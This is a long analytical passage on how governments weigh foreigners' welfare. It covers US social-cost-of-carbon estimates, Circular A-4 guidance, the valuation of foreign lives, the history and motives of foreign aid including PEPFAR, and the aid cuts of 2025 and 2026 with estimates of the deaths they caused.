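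| Obama, 2010 | Worldwide | 50 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% rate, 2007 dollars |
| Trump, 2019 | United States only | 1 to 8 | 7% and 3% rates, 2016 dollars |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 89 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% rate, 2020 dollars |
| Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 140 to 380 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% to 1.5% rates, 2020 dollars |

These figures differ in more than whether they count damage abroad. The large increase in 2023 came partly from newer science and lower discount rates. But the first Trump administration used similar models to Obama's, so most of the fall from $42 (the journalist Lisa Friedman's figure for Obama) to $8 probably came from leaving out damage abroad. The 7% discount rate then lowered it to $1.

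Suppose, roughly in line with those estimates, that a tonne does $42 of damage, of which $8 falls on Americans. A rule that costs Americans $20 for each tonne it avoids fails a cost-benefit test if the agency counts only Americans, but passes if the agency values a dollar of foreigners' losses at more than about 35 cents.

Since *w* compares wellbeing rather than money, an agency that counts a foreigner's dollar the same as an American's has a *w* of only 0.1 if the foreigner has a tenth of an American's income. A government with this weight could have a small aid budget. It would not give these foreigners cash if any of it would be wasted, but it would spend $20 of Americans' money to prevent $8 of damage at home and $34 abroad.

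### The reasons for counting effects abroad

Even the worldwide figure does not prove that officials cared about foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the figure have argued that damage abroad can also hurt Americans and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and want agencies to focus on effects at home.

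The same disagreement runs through *Circular A-4*, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 text directs them to focus on domestic effects. The Office of Management and Budget's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) kept this as the usual approach but gave four examples of when an agency might include foreigners abroad in its main analysis:

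- Effects on foreigners are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to measure.
- They are a useful proxy for wider national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Counting worldwide effects may persuade other countries to regulate too.
- International or domestic law requires or supports a worldwide calculation.

An official with a *w* of zero could accept all four reasons. They were only examples, so the draft did not forbid agencies from counting foreigners for their own sake, but it did not list that as a reason.

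Under the draft, whether a person counted in the main analysis depended on residence as well as citizenship. A Mexican citizen living in Texas counted like an American, but usually no longer counted after moving back to Mexico. An agency that included people abroad had to count a regulation's costs to them as well as its benefits.

Some of the experts who reviewed the draft for the budget office thought it went too far. *Advice on Guidance*, by one reviewer, argued that the main analysis should cover only Americans at home, because any effect on international agreements was uncertain. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University asked agencies to report domestic benefits whenever they reported global ones. The draft already asked for this in most cases. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) found that the final version of November 2023 kept both that request and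 the option of a global analysis.

The final version also let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people. Under its recommended formula, a dollar is worth about 630 times as much to someone with a hundredth of another person's income, compared with 100 times in the logarithmic example. If an agency had applied this formula across borders with a *w* of 1, effects on the world's poorest people could easily have outweighed everything else in the analysis.

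From March 2024, the revised circular applied to newly proposed rules. Febrizio and colleagues report that the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text.

### The rule in 2026

The second Trump administration went further than the 2003 text on carbon. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. Even then, they should look only at domestic effects unless they have to analyse effects abroad, and should not put a dollar value on the damage. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance replaced a Biden-era figure of $190 a tonne.

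Clark's guidance dates from May 2025 and appears to still be in force. In September 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revoked limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, arguing that these emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution (Gross, 2026, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant Rules*).

This policy leaves out climate damage to Americans as well as foreigners, so it doesn't show that *w* is zero. Clark's stated reason was that the estimates are too uncertain, and one of the uncertainties he listed was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. An AI that followed his guidance would put no dollar value on a house flooded by climate change, whether in Florida or Bangladesh. A government can make an AI ignore foreigners' losses without mentioning foreigners, by telling it to leave out a type of harm that falls mostly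 on them.

The administration also played down other costs to Americans. In February 2026, Trump said that repealing climate standards for vehicles would save Americans $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) reports that the government's own analyses estimated that the repeal would cost from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion.

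### The value of a foreign life

Governments also trade money against foreigners' lives, usually without stating what value they place on a life. *Valuing Foreign Lives* (Rowell and Wexler, 2014) compared how American officials do this in several areas of law. The military weighs foreign civilian casualties against military need and sometimes pays compensation for civilians it kills, while environmental regulators decide whether to count deaths abroad at all. *Normative Complexities* (2015), a reply to the article, says the two researchers found "widely divergent practices", with little or no transparency about methods. Rowell later wrote that before the research they thought officials might have developed their own principles for these choices.

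Rowell and Wexler suggest that governments should by default value a foreign life at what people at home would pay to protect it. If each of about 340 million Americans would pay one cent to save a particular foreigner, the government should spend up to $3.4 million to do so. If agencies instead asked foreigners what they would pay to protect themselves, they would put a low value on the lives of poor people, who have little money to offer. Rowell and Wexler's rule avoids this problem, but it counts the foreigner's own wish to live only as far as Americans care about it.

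Giving foreigners no weight doesn't reflect Americans' preferences. *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* points out that traditional American analyses exclude both harm to foreigners and any loss Americans feel because of that harm. In effect, these analyses assume that Americans would pay nothing to save a foreign life. Dana (2009), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Civilizations in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tested this with internet surveys and found that Americans placed substantial value on foreign lives. People may well promise more in a survey than they would pay in tax, but the true amount is unlikely to be zero.

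### Giving these rules to an AI

Suppose an American agency asks an AI whether it should require a safety test for a product that companies sell worldwide. The test would cost Americans $100 million a year. It would prevent losses of $60 million to Americans and $400 million to foreigners, who have a tenth of the average American's income. The AI's answer depends on how the agency tells it to count the $400 million. The last column uses the logarithmic rule to convert each instruction into a welfare weight.

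| Instruction to the AI | Value of foreigners' gain ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) | Equivalent *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only Americans | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Count what Americans would pay to protect the foreigners (10 cents each) | 34 | −6 | 0.0085 |
| Count every dollar equally | 400 | 360 | 0.1 |
| Count everyone's wellbeing equally | 4,000 | 3,960 | 1 |

The AI would recommend against the test under the first two instructions and for it under the other two. The aid budget is little help in predicting which instruction the agency would choose. A government that refuses to send these foreigners one more dollar might give them any of the first three weights. It might even give them the last, if it expected more than 90% of its aid to be wasted.

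Circular A-4 is better evidence because it is already written as instructions to analysts, so an agency could give it to an AI almost unchanged. The 2003 version comes closest to the first row. But the circular covers only regulations, so it would not bind an AI that helps the Pentagon choose targets or the Commerce Department decide who gets an export licence. It is also easy to replace, since the budget office twice changed whose losses belong in the main analysis in less than two years, without an act of Congress. A government could change the instructions of every AI it uses on the same day, whereas human analysts take time to learn new guidance.

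Rowell and Wexler's rule would require the AI to estimate how much Americans care about people they will never meet. In the example, the test is worthwhile if each American would pay 12 cents but not if each would pay only 10, and a survey is unlikely to be accurate to two cents.

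## What does the history of foreign aid show about why governments help foreigners?

Foreign aid is the longest-running case of governments spending their citizens' money on people in poorer countries. It is hard to tell from a single year's budget why they do it, because a recipient can be poor, a former colony and a useful ally all at once. But donors' motives changed at different times over seventy-five years, which makes them easier to tell apart. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, rich countries lost a strategic reason to give aid, but the world's poorest people needed it as much as before.

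### From the Marshall Plan to 2024

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. That was more than 1% of American national income each year, about five times the share that went to aid in 2024. Many Europeans were hungry, but they were much richer than most people in Asia or Africa. Congress passed the plan weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Europeans spent much of the money on American food, fuel and machinery. The plan therefore appealed to anti-communists and exporters who might have had little interest in charity.

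As Europe's empires broke up, most aid went to poorer countries, and both superpowers used it to compete for newly independent states. France and Britain concentrated on their former colonies. *From Empire to Aid* (Ramachandran, 2025) reports that France's Ministry of Cooperation inherited the Ministry of Colonies' building and worked there until 2009. *Need, Merit or Self-Interest* (Hoeffler and Outram, 2008) found that between 1980 and 2004, former colonies got 71% of the aid Britain gave directly to other countries and 51% of France's. More than 40% of America's direct aid went to Egypt and Israel, which had signed an American-sponsored peace treaty in 1979.

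Aid fell in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and recovered after 2000. Some of the increase paid for debt relief and HIV treatment, and some went to Iraq and Afghanistan after the United States and its allies invaded them. Focus 2030 puts aid at 0.37% of donors' national income in 2023 and 0.34% in 2024. About 13% of the 2024 total paid for hosting refugees inside donor countries. Donors may count these costs as aid during a refugee's first year. This money helps foreigners, but not people who stayed in poor countries.

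### The 0.7% target

In the 1950s, the World Council of Churches first suggested an aid target of 1% of national income. The target covered private investment as well as aid, but governments could neither control nor predict private flows, according to the OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a target for government aid alone, 0.7% of national income by the middle of the decade. According to *The accidental birth of official development assistance*, donors did not fully define what counted as official aid until 1972, after they had agreed on the number.

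The resolution asked each rich country to "exert its best efforts", according to Development Initiatives, a research organisation. The United States supported the general aims but refused to commit to a target. In 1974 Sweden became the first country to reach 0.7%, and the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark followed by 1978, according to Devex's *The 0.7 percent club*. Finland reached it once, in 1991. Luxembourg reached it in 2000, Britain in 2013 and Germany in 2016.

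Only four countries exceeded the target in 2024. The OECD's *Official development assistance 2024 figures* (2025) lists Norway at 1.02%, Luxembourg at 1.00%, Sweden at 0.79% and Denmark at 0.71%. Britain had fallen to 0.50%, and UK government statistics show that a fifth of that was spent on refugees and asylum seekers within Britain.

### Did governments give more as they grew richer?

Development Initiatives' *Investments to End Poverty 2018* calculates that aid quadrupled between 1960 and 2017, after inflation, while donors' total national income rose more than sixfold. Income per person rose three- or fourfold. So donors gave more money but a smaller share of their income. The rounded figures below show the trend, using income per person in the United States, the largest donor for most of the period, as an example.

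| Year | US GDP per person (2017 dollars) | US aid, % of national income | All donors' aid, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19,000 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1980 | 32,000 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1990 | 40,000 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 2000 | 50,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2010 | 54,000 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 61,000 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 2024 | 69,000 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Most of the lasting fall happened in the 1960s. Development Initiatives found that the original donors as a group gave the same share in 2017 as in 1970, and that newer donors, which averaged 0.19%, pulled the overall figure down slightly.

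A government with a fixed welfare weight should have given a rising share of income as its citizens grew richer. Suppose there is one poor foreigner, living on $600 a year, for each citizen, and the government's *w* is 0.02. Under the logarithmic rule, it gives until the foreigner's income is 2% of the citizen's. If citizens have $30,000 each, the foreigner is already at that level and the government gives nothing. If citizens' incomes double to $60,000, it gives about $590 per citizen, or 1% of their income. American incomes nearly doubled between 1980 and 2020, yet the share going to aid fell by more than a third.

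Some of that may be because many recipients, above all China, also became richer. But incomes in the poorest African countries grew much more slowly than American incomes. A simpler explanation is that governments adjust last year's aid budget instead of deciding on aid in this way, so the share stays roughly the same unless something disturbs it.

In the past, growth alone did not raise the share of their income that donors gave, so AI may not make rich countries more generous just by making them richer. But even a constant share could do a great deal. Donors gave about $212 billion in 2024, by the preliminary count in the OECD's *Official development assistance (ODA)*. If AI made them ten times richer and the share stayed the same, they would give over $2 trillion a year, or more than $2,500 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. Far less would reach those people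 if donors kept choosing recipients as they do now. In 2016, the countries where three quarters of the world's poorest people lived received only 35% of the aid that Development Initiatives could trace to particular countries.

### Statistical tests of donors' motives

In the best-known study of who gets aid, *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alesina and Dollar (2000) compared the aid that countries received from different donors with the recipients' poverty, policies, colonial past and voting at the United Nations. Political and strategic considerations mattered as much as need and good policy, and colonial ties and alliances were among the strongest influences. Countries that became more democratic also got more aid, other things being equal.

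A link between aid and UN votes is hard to interpret because a donor may be paying for votes or giving to countries that already agree with it. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) separates these possibilities by using the ten of the Council's fifteen seats that rotate among countries, which serve for two years and can't immediately serve again. When a country joins, its vote suddenly becomes valuable, but its poverty and its friendship with the United States rarely change much.

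"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) tracked American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and compared each country with itself in other years. Aid rose by 59% on average while a country was on the UN Security Council. It was no higher than usual in the year before the country was elected to the council, and it returned to about its old level soon after the country left. If aid had risen because membership drew attention to a country's needs, it should have stayed higher for longer.

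The size of the increase also depended on how much the votes mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the third of years with the least coverage, but nearly 170% more in the third with the most, or about 110% more when the analysis also accounted for national income. A country applies for a seat years in advance and can't know whether a war will break out during its term, so this is strong evidence that the United States was paying for influence. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which has always had an American head, also gave members 63% more in the years with the most coverage.

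The sums were modest, though. The average member got an extra $16 million a year from the United States, and $45 million in important years. Council members make up about 6% of the country-years in the study, so the extra money comes to about 4% of all the American aid it covers. The study shows that the United States will use aid to buy votes, but not that most aid has this purpose. The government may be buying other things with the rest, such as military bases.

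Hoeffler and Outram tried to measure how much recipients' need, recipients' merit and donors' self-interest each influenced aid, using data on 22 donors and 186 recipients from 1980 to 2004. They measured need by low income and how much aid other donors gave, and merit by economic growth, democracy and respect for human rights. They measured self-interest by the recipient's trade with the donor and voting with it at the UN. About half of the predicted aid depended on which donor was giving. Of the rest, need accounted for 36%, self-interest for 16% and merit for 2%, with most of the remainder due to factors such as population.

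These percentages probably understate self-interest. Hoeffler and Outram note that differences between donors partly reflect colonial history and alliances, which the 16% doesn't include. The method also calculates each contribution at the variable's average value, so the shares could change if the researchers measured income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

They estimated that the average donor gave 1% less per person when a recipient's income was 1% higher, so donors clearly took need into account. The model predicts that a typical country in sub-Saharan Africa would get $2.81 per person from a donor. It would get only 13 cents more if it became as democratic as the average recipient elsewhere, but $6.74 in total if it traded as much with the donor as recipients elsewhere did. That would take about a tenfold increase in trade, which few poor countries could manage. Still, this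 evidence suggests that a foreign government hoping for favourable treatment would gain more by becoming a large customer than by holding free elections.

Colonial ties have weakened since Alesina and Dollar wrote. Ramachandran measured how much a few donors dominated aid to each African country from 1971 to 2021 and found that their dominance had declined throughout the continent. It was greater in former French colonies than in former British ones, but it fell faster in the French ones. She suggests that new donors and changes in French policy contributed, though her data can't establish the cause. Former colonies may have gained bargaining power as more donors competed for them.

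### The case for moral conviction

David Lumsdaine's *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993) is the fullest case against explaining aid by self-interest. Lumsdaine studied aid from 1949 to 1989 and argued that donors' economic and political interests can't account for it as a whole, and that humanitarian conviction in the donor countries was essential to it.

He looked first at which countries gave the most. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands overtook the United States in the share of income they gave, though none of them was a great power and the Scandinavian countries had few former colonies. If aid were mainly a tool of power, the countries with the most strategic interests abroad should have given the largest shares. Countries that spent heavily on their own poor also tended to give more abroad, which suggests that the same beliefs about poverty lay behind both.

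Lumsdaine also found that the steadiest supporters of aid within donor countries included churches, charities and left-wing parties, rather than the businesses that might profit from it. Finally, he argued that aid changed in ways we would not expect if donors were self-interested. Over the decades, donors gave more of it as grants, sent more to the poorest countries and put more through international bodies, where a single donor has less control.

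The statistical studies don't refute this, because they mostly explain how donors divide aid between recipients. A government may have an aid budget because its voters care about poverty, and its diplomats may then steer the money towards allies. But Lumsdaine's argument fits some donors much better than others. The end of the Cold War, which came at the end of the period he studied, was a good test. American aid fell from 0.21% of national income in 1990 to 0.10% in 2000, while all four countries that had reached 0.7% in the 1970s were still above it in 2000, although some gave less than before. Budget deficits contributed to the American cuts, but rivalry with the Soviet Union had probably been sustaining a large part of American aid, and that rivalry was much less important to the Scandinavians.

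### PEPFAR

The best American example in support of Lumsdaine's view came ten years after his book. In January 2003 George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight HIV, mostly in Africa. This became PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. He said that more than four million Africans needed HIV drugs immediately and only about 50,000 were getting them. A year's treatment had cost $12,000 a few years earlier, but now cost under $300.

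Bush and several of his advisers described the programme as a religious and moral duty. The United States had other motives too. Its intelligence agencies had warned that AIDS could destabilise large countries, and Bush announced the programme two months before invading Iraq, when the country had reason to improve its image. But most of the patients could offer Americans very little, and the United States could have improved its image without treating millions of Africans for decades.

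By 2024 the United States had spent well over $100 billion on PEPFAR, which was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people. The State Department credited the programme with saving 25 million lives, an estimate based on modelling what would have happened without it. Some of that credit belongs to African governments and other donors, who paid for part of the response to HIV. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) gives more direct evidence, using household surveys covering about 1.5 million adults to compare nine countries on which PEPFAR concentrated with 18 other African countries. After the programme began, the odds that an adult would die fell by about 16% more in the first group. That implied about 740,000 deaths averted between 2004 and 2008, before most of today's patients had started treatment.

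If the State Department's figure is roughly right, PEPFAR spent around $4,000 to $5,000 for each life it saved. American regulators will approve rules that cost around $10 million for each American life they save. A government that gave a foreigner's life only 1/2,000 of the weight of an American's would therefore still have found PEPFAR worthwhile. So the programme shows that the government gave foreigners' lives some weight, but not that it gave them much. PEPFAR cost about $6.5 billion a year, including contributions to an international health fund, or roughly 0.02% of American national income.

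An unusual alliance of evangelical Christians, AIDS activists and Black members of Congress pressed for PEPFAR, the American programme to fight AIDS abroad. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed foreign aid and spending on AIDS for years, came to support more help for Africans with HIV. Each side accepted things it disliked. The 2003 law reserved a third of prevention money for programmes that promoted abstinence until marriage, which many public health experts thought ineffective. Barack Obama kept the programme, and Congress renewed it in 2008, 2013 and 2018 and refused the cuts that Donald Trump proposed in his first term.

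The alliance weakened in 2023, when anti-abortion groups accused organisations that received PEPFAR money of promoting abortion. The programme's officials denied that its money paid for abortions, a use American law forbids. Congress failed to agree on another five-year renewal and in March 2024 extended the programme for only one year. Funding continued, but a programme that had saved millions of foreigners had lost support over a dispute between Americans that was unrelated to how well the treatment worked.

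### Tied aid and food aid

A donor *ties* its aid when it requires the recipient to spend the money on goods and services from the donor's country. Ramachandran writes that by 1970 Britain tied almost half of the aid it gave to the Commonwealth. Britain was short of money, and politicians wanted aid to generate orders for struggling industries. Britain abolished tied aid in 2001. Belgium, which saw itself mainly as a trading nation, also tied its aid for a long time.

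Recipients of tied aid get less for the money because they can't shop around. Catrinus Jepma's *The Tying of Aid* (1991), a study for the OECD, estimated that tying raises the cost of goods by 15% to 30%, so $100 of tied aid buys what $77 to $87 would buy on the open market.

A 1954 law set up the American food aid programme that became Food for Peace. At the time, the government owned huge stocks of grain, which it had bought to keep up farmers' incomes. Sending the grain abroad reduced the surplus and helped create future customers. Congress also required American ships to carry at least half of it. Farmers and shipping companies therefore had a stake in the programme, as did some charities, which sold part of the food in poor countries to pay for their other work.

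*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, 2014) showed that the United States shipped more wheat as food aid in the year after a large American harvest, whatever was happening in the countries that received it. Erin Lentz, Simone Passarelli and Christopher Barrett (2013) found that buying food in or near the recipient country got it there about 14 weeks sooner than shipping it from the United States and, for grains, cut the cost by roughly half. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both asked Congress to let more of the food aid budget pay for local purchases, but Congress allowed only small changes to the main programme.

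A government could treat spare computing power the same way. It might give foreigners access to AI when its data centres had capacity left over, and withdraw it when demand at home rose. The amount of help would then depend on the donor's spare capacity rather than on what foreigners needed, so they might not get enough during an epidemic.

Tying can still leave foreigners better off if it makes the budget larger. *Buying Influence* argues that aid would fall even further short of what is needed if it did not benefit commercial interests in donor countries, although their lobbying also distorts where the money goes. If tying makes each dollar worth a fifth less to recipients, they are better off only if lobbying increases the budget by more than a quarter. It is hard to say whether food aid met that condition, because if Congress had not given hungry people surplus wheat, it might have given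 them either cash or nothing.

### Why some programmes lasted

The Marshall Plan was the largest of these programmes relative to national income, but it lasted only four years, as intended. The fixed end date probably made the cost easier for Congress to accept. Aid to Egypt continued for decades because the peace treaty remained valuable to the United States. Food aid lasted because farmers and shippers would have lost business without it. All of these explanations could be true even if the US government cared little about foreigners.

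PEPFAR lasted for a different combination of reasons. It was cheap, and officials could count the people taking the drugs. HIV treatment is also for life, so each new patient made the programme harder to end. Cancelling it would mean taking medicine from identifiable people who would die without it. Religious conservatives defended it to Republicans, while activists and public health experts defended it to Democrats, so its survival didn't depend on which party was in power.

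In Scandinavia, general concern for foreigners did support large aid budgets for half a century. Those countries have strong welfare states and the kind of agreement between parties that Britain had lost by the time it stopped spending 0.7% of its national income on aid.

A government that wanted to share AI with foreigners could copy parts of each. It could pay its own companies to supply models to poor countries, and the companies would lobby to keep the programme, as farmers did for food aid. Recipients might have to accept those companies' models even when a free open-weight model would suit them better. An AI system that managed particular patients' treatment would probably survive a change of government more easily than general access to a chatbot, because ministers would find it harder to switch off.

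## What did the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 show?

By January 2025 PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had survived three changes of president. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Within days the State Department told organisations to stop work already under way. It soon made exceptions for life-saving programmes, but many of these programmes still could not get their money.

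### How the United States closed USAID

USAID had run most American aid programmes since 1961. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, bragged of having put the agency into "the wood chipper" over a weekend. On 10 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. *Financing the transition* reports that about four in five of some 770 global health awards were cancelled. On 1 July the State Department took over the remaining programmes.

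Aid organisations sued, and a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to lift the freeze. On 5 March the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to block his order that the government pay about $2 billion for work already done. The judge also found that the administration had probably acted unlawfully by refusing to spend money that Congress had set aside for aid, but he did not make it restore the cancelled contracts. In August an appeals court overturned his ruling on the unspent money because the aid organisations had no right to bring that claim. It did not decide whether withholding the money was legal. Another judge, in Maryland, ruled that DOGE's part in closing the agency was probably unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later.

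The administration also used *rescissions*, which cancel money that Congress has already appropriated. In July 2025 Congress took back about $8 billion of foreign aid at Trump's request, with no Democratic votes, though senators first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR. In late August Trump proposed to cancel another $4.9 billion. A president may withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a proposal. This money would expire sooner than that, so he could cancel it without Congress agreeing. On 26 September the Supreme Court let him withhold $4 billion.

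For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut global health spending from $10 billion to $3.8 billion, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Congress provided about $9.4 billion in an act that Trump signed in February 2026. The act cut the total budget for diplomacy and foreign aid by about a sixth.

Money that Congress appropriates does not always get spent. *The HIV Deaths Nobody Can Count* (Kapila, 2026) reports that Congress appropriated the same amount for HIV programmes in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the amount paid out fell by 31% in 2025. For 2026, Congress set aside $4.6 billion for direct HIV assistance to other countries, while the administration wanted $2.9 billion. In August, the administration was still delaying payments.

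### How far aid fell

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts official development assistance at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of donors' national income. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, that was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. Twenty-six of the 34 donors gave less.

| Donor | Aid in 2025 ($ billion) | Change from 2024 |
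|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29.1 | −17.4% |
| United States | 29.0 | −56.9% |
| United Kingdom | 17.2 | −10.8% |
| Japan | 16.2 | −5.6% |
| France | 14.5 | −10.9% |
| All donors | 174.3 | −23.1% |

The United States accounted for about three quarters of the fall. Its aid dropped to just under 0.1% of national income, about the same as in 2000. More than a fifth of the American reduction was in aid to Ukraine rather than programmes for the poor. Other donors' combined aid fell by about 8%, partly because they spent less on refugees inside their own countries, money that had never reached poor countries.

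Still, the poorest countries lost heavily. Direct aid to the countries the UN lists as least developed fell by 25.8%, and humanitarian aid by 35.8%. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donor countries and EU institutions combined, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries. Almost half of Ukraine's total came as loans that the G7 countries arranged to repay from the earnings on frozen Russian assets, so the total overstates what European taxpayers gave up.

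In April the OECD expected aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026. Its June report, *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), projected a 6.9% fall, on a slightly different measure that subtracts loan repayments. That would bring aid to $152 billion, the lowest since 2014. By 2028, aid is projected to be 9.9% below its 2025 level and equal to 0.21% of donors' national income. The projected fall reflects donors' choices rather than slow growth. If they kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, aid would be 4.4% higher by 2028.

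The OECD also expects health aid to be 29% to 46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and aid for malaria control to be as much as 59.6% lower. These figures are less certain than the totals because, for most sectors, the OECD assumes that each donor still divides its aid as it did in 2024. That assumption leads to a large projected fall for malaria control, since the United States paid for so much of it. Donors could decide to protect malaria programmes, and the detailed figures for 2025 are not due until this month.

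### Why Britain, Germany and France cut aid

ISGlobal's *Rupture, Not Transition* calculates that between 2023 and 2026 British aid will fall by 45%, German aid by more than 36% and French aid by about a third. None of these governments accused its aid agency of being a fraud, as Musk and Trump did.

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, announced in February 2025 that Britain would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence, and said he was not happy to do it. French governments cut aid repeatedly to reduce a budget deficit that was 5.8% of GDP in 2024, almost twice the European Union's limit.

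Germany's coalition also gave the budget as its reason for cutting aid. But Germany had changed its constitution in March 2025 to allow almost unlimited borrowing for defence, so it did not have to take money from aid to buy tanks. Aid stayed under the ordinary borrowing limit, and the coalition gave priority to other spending under that limit, such as pensions and roads.

### Estimates of the deaths

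American officials have insisted that nobody died because of the cuts, while some of their critics cite 14 million deaths. The larger figures are projections that depend mostly on how much aid the researchers assumed would disappear.

| Estimate | Assumed cut | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet*, 2025 | 83% of USAID funding in 2025, then all of it | 14 million by 2030 (8.5 to 19.7 million) |
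| *The Lancet Global Health*, 2026, mild scenario | All donors reduce aid by about 11% a year | 9.4 million by 2030 (6.2 to 12.6 million) |
| *The Lancet Global Health*, 2026, severe scenario | All donors cut much more deeply | 22.6 million by 2030 (16.3 to 29.3 million) |
| Center for Global Development, outlays | Fall in US health and humanitarian payments in fiscal 2025 | 0.5 to 1 million from one year's cuts |
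| Center for Global Development, commitments | Fall in new US commitments in fiscal 2025 | 0.7 to 1.6 million a year |

The *Lancet* study covered 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 and grouped them by how much USAID spent per person each year. It compared each country's death rate with its own rate in other years, adjusting for income, health spending, sanitation and other conditions. Death rates were 15% lower at the highest level of funding (at least $7.10 per person) than at the lowest (under $2). The researchers calculated from this that USAID had prevented 92 million deaths. They then simulated each country up to 2030, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with the cuts, and found 14 million more deaths with the cuts.

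Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) disputes the estimate that USAID prevented 92 million deaths. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, so the estimate credits USAID with more than the whole improvement. Reason concedes that this comparison ignores ageing. With age-adjusted rates, the improvement amounts to 160 million fewer deaths, and the estimate credits USAID with 58% of them.

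That isn't a strict contradiction, because some death rates would have risen without aid. Annual AIDS deaths, for example, were rising in 2001. But 92 million is still hard to believe, because USAID supplied only about a sixth of the world's aid, and some of the improvement happened in China and India, where it spent very little per person.

The researchers compared countries that received different amounts of USAID funding. As a check, they looked at deaths from injuries, which the funding should not affect, and found no apparent effect. Reason therefore goes too far in describing the study as a correlation between two rising or falling lines. A more likely problem is that countries that got more from USAID often got more from other donors too. The main analysis did not adjust for other donors' aid, so its estimate for USAID may include lives that those donors helped to save.

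*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), the *Lancet Global Health* study, used a similar method for aid from all donors. It covers fewer countries, but they have 6.3 billion people, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The lower figure of 9.4 million partly reflects a smaller assumed American cut. Davide Rasella, who worked on both studies, told Devex that the reduction now looked like less than 40%, rather than the 83% Rubio had announced.

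The size of the cut does not fully explain the difference between the two projections, though. If aid falls by 11% a year from 2025, it will average about a third less over the six years. That is twice the sixth of aid that USAID provided, yet the newer study projects a third fewer deaths, or only about a third as many per dollar withdrawn. USAID spent more on health than many donors, so its dollars may have saved more lives than average, but the newer result is still a reason to distrust the estimate of 14 million deaths.

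The Center for Global Development (2025) used a much simpler method:

deaths = dollars cut ÷ cost of saving one life

It put the cost of saving a life at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. American health payments were $3.1 billion lower in fiscal 2025 than the year before, which at $3,457 per life implies about 900,000 deaths. Including humanitarian aid raises the estimate to a million. The lower estimate of 500,000 comes from comparing 2025 with 2023 instead of 2024, so the range does not measure uncertainty about the cost per life. Researchers also disagree about how much American health aid fell. *Financing the transition* puts the fall at more than $9 billion.

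This method assumes that officials cut good and bad programmes alike and that nobody replaces the lost money. With HIV, however, officials gave priority to treatment, and some African governments paid for drugs themselves. In *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*, the think tank reports that the number of people on treatment with PEPFAR's support fell by 3.7 million, mostly in South Africa, across the 31 countries that saw a drop during 2025, and then recovered almost everywhere. The total for the year was 20.5 million, only 100,000 fewer than in 2024. The funding cuts alone had implied about 200,000 HIV deaths a year, but the think tank now expects considerably fewer.

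The recovery may be less complete than it looks. The data are unofficial and contain errors. Kapila notes that clinics that had treated almost 442,000 people stopped reporting, and nobody knows what happened to those patients. Spending on HIV prevention fell by 51%, and new infections can take years to cause death.

### Deaths that people have observed

No one has counted deaths from the aid cuts worldwide. A Boston University tracker stood at 781,343 at the end of July 2026, but that figure comes from multiplying modelled death rates by the time elapsed. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency, estimates that 570,000 people (range 430,000 to 780,000) died of AIDS-related causes in 2025. The UNAIDS estimate relies on assumptions about how many people die when treatment stops, so, as Kapila points out, it isn't independent evidence that the cuts killed anyone.

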